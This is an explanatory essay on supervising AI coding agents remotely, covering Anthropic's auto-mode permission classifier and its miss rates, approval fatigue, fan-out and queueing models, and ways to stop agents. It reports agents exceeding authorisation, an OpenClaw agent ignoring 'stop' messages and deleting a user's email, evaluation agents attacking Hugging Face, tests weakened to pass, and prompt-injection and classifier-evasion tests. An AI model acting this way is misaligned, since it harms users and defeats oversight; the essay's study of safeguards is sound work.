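The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that persuasive ones could not lead the classifier to a bad decision. An operator lacks this protection when the agent has written part of the approval card.

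When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. It may also ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approval, or ends the run if it has no interface for asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* adds that no mode automatically approves deletions of critical folders or any action covered by a user's "ask" rule.

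The March post gives error rates for the fast filter and for the complete classifier:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step removes nearly all the needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague instruction as permission. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

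Some of the 52 cases were collected because an employee had refused the action. People working on their own projects sometimes catch such actions, and they may have caught some of the nine that the classifier missed. The 1,053 testers' results are therefore a poor measure of how well human review can work at its best.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the classifier missed most dangerous actions in tasks they deliberately made ambiguous. They say that this workload differs from Anthropic's and that their result does not contradict Anthropic's figures.

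If Anthropic's rates applied to the 20 agents in the running example, which together take 2,000 actions an hour, the classifier would block about eight harmless actions an hour. Most of these blocks make the agent retry and don't involve the operator. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would let a harmful action through about once every 29 hours.

Needless blocks alone would rarely return a session to manual approval. An agent taking 100 actions an hour would need about 50 hours to accumulate 20 of them. A phone user who gets a permission prompt after repeated blocks should assume that something unusual has happened. The agent may be pushing against a limit, or the task may require something that the classifier blocks. The request needs more thought than most, and the user may not have looked at the session for hours. The prompt should list the blocked actions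 and why they were blocked, because testers who got no such warning approved 85% of the commands that the classifier would have stopped.

### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts whose owners had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

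Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may differ in other ways. For example, developers who expect trouble may prefer manual approval. Assigning the mode at random would remove such differences on average.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions only. Suppose 24 of every 100,000 sessions contain serious harm in each mode, and the safety systems flag 381 manual sessions and 1,000 auto sessions per 100,000. Serious harm would then appear in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto sessions, even though both modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, and the real flagging rates may be similar in the two modes. Without the real rates, the comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer but doesn't establish that it is.

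### The dispute over replacing human approval

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be judged against what people actually do, which is often to approve prompts by reflex or switch them off. The March post says auto mode is arguably a regression for someone who carefully checks every action, and both posts recommend human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Anthropic also describes an internal case in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier stopped it.

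This argument is strong for the quarter of sessions that would otherwise start with no prompts, but weaker for a careful reviewer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it promotes auto mode as a way to leave agents running for longer.

Anthropic also cites outside tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

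Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file that it reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance to these attacks explains most of that result.

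The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees with Anthropic that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack disguised as an ordinary software package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That protection works even when the operator is tired, but an agent that has to change a live database needs access to it.

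Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents wears down the attention and judgement it requires, and that current products make this worse. They want to keep people involved but change the conditions in which those people make decisions. They also warn that, in the longer term, if developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train agents, tired operators may end up rewarding confident summaries that are easy to skim. They do not show that this has happened.

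Their first remedy is to add a deliberate step before approval. The operator might record a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" In batch review, the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. Employers could also plant known errors among the agent's outputs and give operators who miss one a break or retraining. People would rotate between tasks before their attention fades.

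Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how quickly people approve requests is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. They also acknowledge that people may simply wait before they tap once review time becomes a target, and that early evidence suggests users dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. They answer the objection that better explanations would be enough by arguing that explanations depend on the same attention that agent use reduces, and can raise trust when it isn't deserved.

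Both sides, including Mitchell and colleagues, favour automatic checks and limits on what an agent may do, so that people decide only where judgement is necessary. They disagree about how much a person can add to those decisions. The 17% refusal rate among fairly fresh testers suggests that breaks and rotation won't be enough by themselves. The results with fuller displays suggest that people can do much better than they do with a bare prompt. A fairer test, which none of these experiments ran, would compare the classifier with alert people who receive a few well-explained requests about their own projects, only rarely dangerous ones.

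### Remedies for a phone

| Remedy | Evidence with agents | Use on a phone |
|---|---|---|
| Permission classifier | Far more dangerous commands blocked in Anthropic's test; many missed on ambiguous tasks | Good, since most decisions need no answer |
| Summary of the consequence | Fewer unsafe approvals than a short description; advantage over a full log uncertain | Good, if the summary is short |
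| Fewer prompts, selected by a model | No better judgement in an 11-minute exercise | Good, but unproven over a day |
| Standing rules for broad categories | More overreach than deciding case by case | Better written at a desk |
| Planted test requests | Proposal | Good |
| Questions before approval | Proposal | Poor for long answers, possible with one tap |
| Batch review | Proposal | Small batches only |
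| Rotation | Proposal | Requires a second person |
| Countdown to cancel | Proposal | Reversible actions only |

Planted requests suit a phone because each adds only one notification. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a single planted request per person. An app could send one a week and block the fake action even if the operator approves it. Someone who catches half of these requests would miss five in a row only about 3% of the time, so a run of five misses would be good evidence of a problem. More frequent tests would make bad requests more common, which might keep operators alert, but would also give them more to review.

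Yan suggests a short countdown, after which a reversible action would go ahead unless the user had cancelled it. The user could still undo it afterwards. On a phone, a user might fail to cancel only because the notification arrived late or they were driving. The delay alone is therefore no protection, and the action has to remain reversible for as long as the user might be out of reach.

Software could also learn from people's past answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues surveyed 205 people about sharing personal data with an AI assistant and built a model that predicted their decisions with 85.1% accuracy. They also found that people often grant too much access or too little. Copying an operator's approvals would be even riskier, because the records don't show which ones the operator considered carefully and which they gave because they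 were tired. In Claude Code, a program that always predicted "approve" would match users' decisions about 97% of the time while letting every dangerous command through.

An easier measure is to postpone the hard decisions. An operator who is out shopping can leave Claude Code's request for a database change unanswered until they reach a desk, though the agent may sit idle until then. "Ask" rules for the few actions that could do lasting damage would keep those decisions with a person while the classifier handles the rest.

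Careful answers also take longer. Volunteers needed 33 seconds per request with the consequence display, so answering 20 requests an hour would take 11 minutes, compared with about five and a half with the short description. Neither figure includes the time an operator needs to recall what each agent was doing.

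## How many agents one person can supervise

Careful judgement takes time, and an operator with several agents has to divide that time among them. Robotics researchers studied the same problem two decades ago and introduced the idea of fan-out, the number of machines that one person can keep working acceptably.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate fan-out from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot works acceptably without attention. Their example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, where it stops and waits. Its neglect time is therefore roughly the time to the next obstacle. Interaction time is how long the user needs to get the robot back to acceptable work. With *NT* for neglect time and *IT* for interaction time,

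$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT + IT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes two minutes. While it works, the operator has time to help six others, so the fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 12/2 + 1 = 7.

Raising neglect time doesn't always help. Detailed instructions may let an agent work alone for longer, but the time spent writing them counts as interaction time. If an operator spends an hour writing a specification and the agent then works alone for six hours, the fan-out is still seven. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time. If the agents worked at half speed, the operator could run 13 of them, but together they would produce no more than the original seven.

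Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, break interaction time into four parts: looking over all the robots and picking one, recalling what it was doing, working out a solution, and entering a command. Picking and recalling probably take longer as the number of robots grows, so each added agent can also lengthen the interactions with the others.

Screen size also affects fan-out. When Olsen and Wood cut the resolution of their display from 1600×1200 pixels to 800×600, so that users had to scroll, the effort per interaction rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the type of robot. The same increase would reduce the fan-out in the example from seven to between five and six. However, their users were dragging robots through a maze, and the increase may be larger for someone reading a long diff on a phone.

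The basic formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time a drone spends waiting, either because the operator is busy with another drone or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1$$

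Here *WT* is the waiting time, and *IT* includes the time needed to recall what a drone was doing. If recalling an agent's task adds one minute to each interaction and the agent also waits one minute for attention, the fan-out drops from seven to 12/(3 + 1) + 1 = 4.

This version of the formula is more a rough penalty for waiting than an exact derivation. It counts a minute an agent spends waiting the same as a minute the operator spends helping, even though the operator can do other work while the agent waits. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction. Waiting time also depends on the number of agents, so one minute may be right for four agents but far too short for ten.

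### Workload and waiting

In the same example, each agent needs two minutes of attention in every 14, or a seventh of one person's time, so 20 agents need about 2.9 operators working without breaks.

People can't work that way for long. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four of these agents would keep one person busy 57% of the time and five would take 71%, so 20 agents would need four people, each working just over that threshold. The threshold is a rule of thumb from other kinds of work, and it may be different for someone reading code on a phone.

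Part of the reason for leaving slack is mathematical. If problems arrive at random, each takes an average time *s* to solve, and the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the time, then in the simplest queueing model the average wait is

$$W = s\,\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$$

If problems take two minutes to handle, the wait for the operator is two minutes when the operator is busy half the time, 4.7 minutes at 70%, 18 minutes at 90% and 38 minutes at 95%. The operator can clear a backlog only in spare time, which is 1 − *ρ* of the total, so a backlog lasts much longer when spare time is scarce.

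This model assumes that new problems keep arriving however many are already waiting. Stuck agents are more forgiving, because an agent that is waiting for help doesn't ask for more. Engineers have a standard model for this situation, originally for a technician who repairs a group of machines. With random times that average 12 minutes of work and two of help, it gives these results for one operator:

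| Agents | Operator busy | Average wait for help | Agents working on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 1.1 min | 3.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.6 min | 3.8 |
| 7 | 81% | 3.2 min | 4.9 |
| 10 | 96% | 6.9 min | 5.7 |
| 20 | Nearly 100% | 26 min | 6.0 |

The basic formula allows one operator seven agents, but only 4.9 of them are working on average, because their problems don't arrive in perfect rotation as the formula assumes. Going from 10 agents to 20 barely increases the number working. The operator can restart one agent every two minutes, and each then works for 12 minutes, so no more than six can be working on average. With 20 agents, the other 14 are waiting or getting help.

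The averages also assume that agents get stuck independently. If a mistake in a shared instruction file causes five agents to go wrong at once, an operator who needs two minutes for each reaches the last one after eight minutes, although the average wait in the table is 1.6 minutes. With 20 agents, the last would wait 38 minutes. If one correction fixes the shared file, the operator should make it before dealing with individual agents.

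All of this assumes an operator who does nothing else. Someone who looks at the phone for five minutes every half hour can give two agents two minutes each. Each agent works for 12 minutes, waits for 16 and then gets two minutes of help, so on average fewer than one is working. Keeping both busy between checks would require a neglect time of 28 minutes. Conklin and colleagues criticise systems that assume a reviewer brings the same capacity to every case. The capacity of an operator with a phone may be close to zero during a meeting and high an hour later.

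A team can share its agents, as aviation researchers propose for remotely piloted aircraft. NASA's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* considers a team of *m* pilots who jointly manage *N* flights, switching between aircraft and tasks. In the example, if four operators each supervise their own five agents, the average wait is about 98 seconds. If they share all 20 agents and whoever is free takes the next problem, the wait drops to about 22 seconds.

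But a person who picks up an unfamiliar agent has to learn what it was doing. If sharing agents adds one minute to every interaction, the average wait rises to about 106 seconds, which cancels the gain. A team is probably better off if each person supervises their own agents and colleagues step in only when someone is overloaded or away.

### Experiments with drones and robots

People manage more machines when they do less for each one. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared earlier studies by the number of vehicles that a single operator controlled effectively:

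| What was left to the operator | Vehicles per operator |
|---|---|
| Much of the navigation or the management of the mission | 1–2 |
| Approving or choosing among the automation's proposals, with some help with navigation | 4–5 |
| High-level decisions, with navigation automatic or subject only to a veto | 8–12 |

All the studies used simulations, and the reviewers had to estimate afterwards how much automation each one had. Expert observers generally decided whether the operators' performance was acceptable. The highest figure, 12, is for missiles that fly one way at high speed, which leaves a person little time to do more than choose their targets. The table is therefore better evidence of the trend than of any particular number.

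For coding agents, manual approval resembles the middle row, and running an agent with a permission classifier is closer to the last row. The comparison suggests that an operator who stops approving individual actions might handle about twice as many agents. It also suggests a risk, because in one of the reviewed studies, operators became used to accepting the automation's usually correct proposals, and the drones then destroyed more non-targets.

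Cummings, Bruni and colleagues also describe the US Army's Patriot missile system, which in the Iraq war fired unless its operators objected within about 15 seconds. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators lacked training, so a longer time limit alone might not have saved the aircraft.

#### What operators fail to notice

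An experiment by Cummings and Mitchell shows how time is spent when one person runs several machines. Twelve people, most with some experience as pilots, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. They trained for at least 90 minutes, then completed two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced them to change the plan and one with 13. The software had four versions, each used by three people, ranging from a table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

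Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed a problem, compared with 82 seconds while the operator worked on their problem and 35 seconds while the operator finished with another drone. For example, operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling, or let one fly into a threatened area. Failing to notice problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

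When the researchers added these delays to the fan-out formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%. The drop was smallest for the most automated version, so automating the arming and firing reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. The drop was largest for a version that warned of busy periods and recommended schedule changes, because its users concentrated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones.

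Twelve people are too few for precise figures. The software also couldn't observe what people had noticed, so the researchers inferred that an operator had missed a problem whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing. Some of that time may have been hesitation. Missed problems still matter for phone monitoring, because an operator on a phone has even less chance of noticing a problem that triggers no alert, and a faster way to answer requests wouldn't change that.

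#### Better robots and faster robots

Olsen and Wood tested how much robots' ability affects the number one person can supervise. They gave groups of eight people 18 simulated robots each and had them race to find ten targets in a maze, with cash prizes for the fastest. The simplest robot stopped at every obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and the most capable planned a path around any obstacles it could see nearby. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once.

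| Robot | Fan-out with many obstacles | Fan-out with fewer obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off them | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The effort per interaction barely changed, so most of the difference came from how long the robots kept going alone. An easier maze helped the best robot most. The number of agents someone can supervise on routine bug fixes is therefore a poor guide to how many they can supervise on an unfamiliar codebase.

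Speed had the opposite effect. When the bouncing robots moved five times as fast, they reached the next obstacle sooner and fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6. A faster AI model could lower fan-out for coding agents too. If an agent gets through the same work in half the time but asks just as many questions, the questions arrive twice as often.

Motivation also affected the results. In earlier trials without prizes, some students just put in the time and collected their pay, and the researchers judged from video that they could have run more robots. Measured fan-out can therefore reflect effort as well as ability.

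#### Watching without intervening

A person who has to watch for trouble is busy even when none occurs. The fan-out formula doesn't count this work, so it allows an unlimited number of agents if they never need help. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* examined monitoring alone, because earlier estimates for automated vehicles and robots ranged from two to 12 per person and most had mixed watching with intervening. In the study, 24 participants monitored between three and nine simulated vehicles in a realistic suburban environment. Coventry University, where the researchers work, gives five vehicles per person as the number that keeps operations efficient without overwhelming the operator.

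Vehicles on a suburban road are easier to judge at a glance than a coding agent's log, since most people know what a car should do at a junction. But a supervisor usually has more time to react to a bad edit than to a child stepping into the road. Five is therefore a useful reference point for how many agents one person can watch live, but it is not a measured limit for agents.

In field exercises for DARPA, the US military's research agency, a single commander deployed a swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles in mock towns, which seems to contradict the lower numbers above. According to Oregon State University, whose researchers studied the commanders, each one chose a "play", as a quarterback does in American football, and made small adjustments to it instead of driving individual vehicles.

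According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander still completed the missions. Julie Adams, who led the research, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier work, adding ground robots had increased workload and often worsened performance. She noted that drones in the air meet fewer obstacles.

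The commander supervised a modest number of plays, each carried out by many robots. The equivalent for coding is a lead agent that divides a task among subagents. The operator then follows one conversation instead of 20 but sees little of what each subagent does. Richard and colleagues list such delegation among the things that make agents harder to supervise.

### Remote helpers for driverless cars

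Robotaxi companies run much higher ratios of cars to remote assistants than the Coventry experiment suggests. Cruise, which General Motors has since closed, told CNBC in November 2023 that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one for every 43 cars, although not all the cars are on the road at once.

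These assistants mostly answer requests. When a car can't determine whether a lane is closed, it sends a request to an assistant, who looks at the camera images and replies. The car still drives itself, and nobody has to watch the other 42 cars while the assistant answers.

Cruise's figures are consistent with the workload calculation. Twenty cars that each need help 3% of the time would keep one assistant busy 60% of the time, below the 70% threshold. Within the ranges Cruise gave, the load could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

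A company can operate this way only if the car detects when it needs help and can stay safe until help arrives, so the ratio depends heavily on the car. Similarly, a person who only answers agents' questions could perhaps supervise dozens of agents, provided they ask whenever they should. If an agent deletes the wrong folder without asking, this system does not alert the supervisor.

### Why watching is hard

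People are poor at watching for rare events and soon get worse at it, so watching the agents that don't ask is an unreliable remedy. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem during and after the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. In an experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face in small, regular steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed about one in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

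Mackworth's volunteers watched a single pointer for an unmistakable signal. A person watching an agent has a more interesting task, which may help them stay alert, but the warning sign could be one wrong file name in a long command. Other things on their phone can also easily distract them.

In a 1983 article, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the jobs that suit them least. Designers automate what they can, and the operator has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over demands more skill than routine operation, yet the operator gets less practice. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and add that people who rely on agents while learning a new kind of work may never acquire the skill. They describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

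In an experiment published in 1995, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested what happens when people have to take over from an automated system. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, an early, rule-based kind of AI program. The system did nothing, gave advice, acted with the participant's consent, acted unless the participant objected, or decided everything, depending on the group. Then it failed, and participants had to decide by themselves.

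After the automation failed, people who had worked with full automation took longer to make their first decisions than people who had worked by hand. They had perceived about as much of the situation but understood less of what it meant. These effects, known as the out-of-the-loop problem, were smaller in the groups with intermediate automation. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people understand a situation better when they take part in the decisions than when they only observe them.

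For an agent, the equivalent moment comes when it asks a difficult question after an hour of work. Someone who helped choose the design and settled one or two points along the way will probably answer faster and better than someone who started the agent and left. A few well-placed questions can therefore be worth the interaction time, even though they lower the fan-out. They serve a different purpose from command approvals, which people scrutinize less after long runs of harmless prompts.

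### How long agents run and how many people use at once

In February 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how autonomously its agents work. The median turn in Claude Code, measured from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

If the operator spends two minutes on an agent after each turn, the fan-out is 1.4 agents for 45-second turns and 23.5 for 45-minute turns. Short turns therefore leave little time for a second agent, while long, well-defined tasks let one person run many. Turn length is only an upper limit on neglect time, the time an agent works acceptably without attention, because an agent can go wrong in minute three and keep working until minute 45.

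New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to stepping in when something needs correction.

That is plausible, though an interruption may also mean that the user changed their mind or got impatient. The interruption rate also doesn't measure how many turns should have been interrupted but weren't. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, which means much of the supervision depended on the agent's judgment about when to ask.

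Good data on how many agents people run at once is harder to find than anecdotes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in January 2026 that he ran five sessions in his terminal and another five to ten on the web. He is an expert user of his own company's product, so his practice is weak evidence of what typical developers do.

His 10 to 15 sessions are two or three times the number of drones that people managed when they approved the automation's decisions. One likely reason is that a coding agent left waiting for an hour only finishes late, whereas a drone left waiting over a target may be shot down. An operator who doesn't mind idle agents can start more of them than the formula gives and gain a little extra output, as the table of waiting times shows. This is dangerous if any agent is doing something that can't wait.

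### More agents, less scrutiny

As agents improve, neglect time and fan-out should both rise. But longer runs also leave the operator more unseen work to review at each check. An agent that takes 100 actions an hour completes 20 in 12 minutes and 75 in 45 minutes. If each check lasts two minutes, the time available to review each action falls from six seconds to 1.6.

The relation holds in general. If an agent takes one action every *g* seconds while it works, and the operator uses the whole of each interaction for review, then

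$$\text{review time per action} = \frac{g}{\text{fan-out} - 1}$$

An agent that takes 100 actions an hour acts every 36 seconds on average (*g*). An operator who wants to spend five seconds on every action can therefore supervise about eight agents, however long each one can work alone. The real number is lower, because the operator spends part of each interaction remembering the task and typing a reply. An operator who supervises more agents than that has to leave some actions unread.

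Long runs also give mistakes more time to spread. Suppose an agent goes wrong at a random moment and the operator finds out only when the run ends. In a 12-minute run, the agent will work in the wrong direction for six minutes on average and take about ten actions in that time. In a 45-minute run, it will take nearly 40, and some of them may build on each other.

Fan-out doesn't measure any of this. It is the number of machines working acceptably, and someone has to define "acceptably". Olsen and Goodrich illustrate the difficulty with a robot that closes in on its target at full speed while heading into a dead end, from which it will have to back out. Measured by current progress, the robot is doing well. An agent that passes tests by weakening them would also count as working.

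Large companies can also fall behind in overseeing their agents. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI security evaluation that involved about 1,200 agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Reports that OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR published in August show that OpenAI identified its agents' role only days later.

A better measure for an operator would combine output with the share of serious mistakes caught in time. The operator could start with two or three agents, plant a few harmless errors, and add another agent only while still catching most of them. An operator who can run ten agents but catches most of the planted errors only when running four or fewer has a limit of four for work that could do lasting damage. For documentation or throwaway prototypes, where a missed mistake wastes an hour at most, ten agents may be reasonable.

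## Stopping an agent from a distance

An operator who catches a mistake still has to stop the agent in time. "Stop" can mean any of at least seven commands, which rely on different components and leave different things running.

| Command | What has to cooperate | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent | The agent, which has to read the message and follow it | Everything, until the agent reads the message |
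| Pause it | The software that runs the agent | Background commands and jobs on other machines |
| Refuse one action | The software that holds the action back | The session, in which the agent may try another way |
| End the session | The software that runs the agent | Subagents and background commands, depending on the product |
| Kill the process | The computer's operating system | Jobs on other machines; other software may also restart the agent |
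| Revoke credentials | The service that accepts them, such as an email provider | The agent, and anything the service has already started |
| Undo | Whatever holds the earlier version | Sent messages, payments and leaked data |

Redirecting is the slowest to take effect. According to Anthropic, if an operator writes to Claude Code while it is running tool calls, the model gets the message only when those calls finish. A command that deletes a large folder will therefore finish before the model reads "leave that folder alone". OpenClaw's *Release notes* (2026) describe a partial improvement: users on some connections can correct OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before it finishes a response. Even a message that arrives in time may not help, since developers have found it hard to get an agent back on track mid-task.

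Pressing Esc at the terminal interrupts Claude Code, but any messages the operator had queued then go out immediately, so the agent may start working again on an instruction from ten minutes ago. An agent that looks idle may also still have a command running, because Claude Code usually moves a command that reaches its time limit to the background and lets it continue.

To refuse an action, the operator has to answer the permission prompt itself. Claude Code's agent view is a terminal screen that lists background sessions. If the operator types a reply there to a session with an open permission prompt, Anthropic explains, the reply joins a queue and the prompt stays unanswered. A reply of exactly `/stop` ends the session at once. Closing the terminal does not end the session, because a separate supervisor process keeps it running, and `/exit` only disconnects the operator.

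A user may need to stop subagents and background commands separately from the main agent. A phone connected through Remote Control shows running subagents and can stop them one at a time. It cannot kill a process with a shell command, because shell commands typed on the phone go to the model as ordinary messages.

In OpenClaw, `/stop` clears the chat's queue, cancels its subagents and reports how many it failed to stop. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* warns that clean-up may still be unfinished when the request is acknowledged. A plain abort request from other software leaves the subagents working if it doesn't name a particular run. Commands the agent has put in the background need a separate kill instruction. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* tells users to ask the agent to run that instruction, so this step depends on the agent they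 are trying to stop.

Killing the process doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but the work may start again. OpenClaw's agents run inside a program called the Gateway, which has its own stop command. All Things How, a how-to site, says users often confuse it with the command that stops an agent. When the Gateway restarts, recently interrupted subagents resume from their saved transcripts, even if the user killed the Gateway too abruptly for it to record the interruption. Someone who restarts it to inspect the damage may therefore also restart the subagents that caused it. In Claude Code's server mode, a message from a phone revives a crashed session, so asking the agent whether it has stopped can start it again.

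An operator can revoke credentials from outside the agent, but the screen may not show the change immediately. In OpenClaw's shared sessions, a person's revoked access can briefly still look available until the screen refreshes or the Gateway refuses an action, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* (2026).

Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. In Claude Code, pressing Esc once interrupts the agent, and pressing it twice opens a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session, according to Anthropic. Such a menu can't recall a sent message. Root.cz's *OpenClaw začal mazat inbox ředitelce pro bezpečnost AI v Metě* reports that OpenClaw sent more than 500 messages to the software engineer Chris Boyd, his wife and random contacts after he connected it to his iMessage account.

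### The inbox that Summer Yue could not save from her phone

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried and failed to use her phone to stop an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so she connected it to her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to.

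By her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. Compaction replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to keep it within what the model can process at once. The summary left out her instruction to wait. She had never seen this happen with the test inbox.

Her screenshots show that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. In a comment in one of them, it described a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. Another comment was an instruction to keep looping until the old mail was gone.

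Yue ran to the Mac mini. She later wrote to the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had "killed all the processes on the host" (IBTimes UK, *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*).

PC Gamer noticed that Yue had never sent the word "stop" by itself. Another user told her that this would have aborted the task, and that she should repeat it if several tasks were queued. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a change to the program's code, supports this explanation. Before the change, the software recognised a stop command only if the entire message was `/stop`, "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". If Yue's version worked this way, none of her messages triggered an abort, and the software passed them to the model as ordinary conversation.

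The developers soon added her phrases as stop commands. The code change covered "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", and the late-February release notes from OpenClaw (2026) add "do not do that". Matching is still strict, so the agent treats "stop, you're deleting my email" as ordinary conversation. "Wait" is no longer in the documented list, although it is natural to type in a panic.

A stop request sent as a chat message depends on the agent reading and obeying it, unless other software intercepts it first. Programming that software to recognize more phrases makes interception more likely, but the user still has to type one of them. A stop button avoids this problem by sending a fixed command to the software around the model. It should also show separately when the phone has sent the command, when the computer has received it, and when the processes have ended.

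Yue might also have cut the agent off by removing its access in her email account's settings. This doesn't require the agent's cooperation, but finding the right menu also takes time.

Accounts of the damage differ widely. TechBriefly (2026) reports 200 deleted emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, as does an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*. IBTimes UK reports thousands, and Tom's Hardware reports an entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

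All these accounts rest on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer raised the possibility that the episode wasn't real. It is also unclear how much email she permanently lost. According to The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire*, the agent trashed and archived the emails. The screenshots show Gmail commands, and Gmail normally keeps trashed mail for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover much of it.

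The Indian Express adds that the agent afterwards wrote a rule into its persistent memory that it must present a plan and get approval before any bulk action. A rule stored outside the conversation can survive compaction, but it works only if the agent follows it.

### A budget of 152 seconds

The values here for the loop's total delay formula are illustrative. They assume that the operator has the phone nearby and responds to a push notification.

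| Step | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the event | 5 s | 5 s |
| The notification reaches the phone | 2 s | 7 s |
| The operator notices it | 90 s | 97 s |
| The operator understands the problem | 40 s | 137 s |
| The operator sends a stop command | 5 s | 142 s |
| The command takes effect | 10 s | 152 s |

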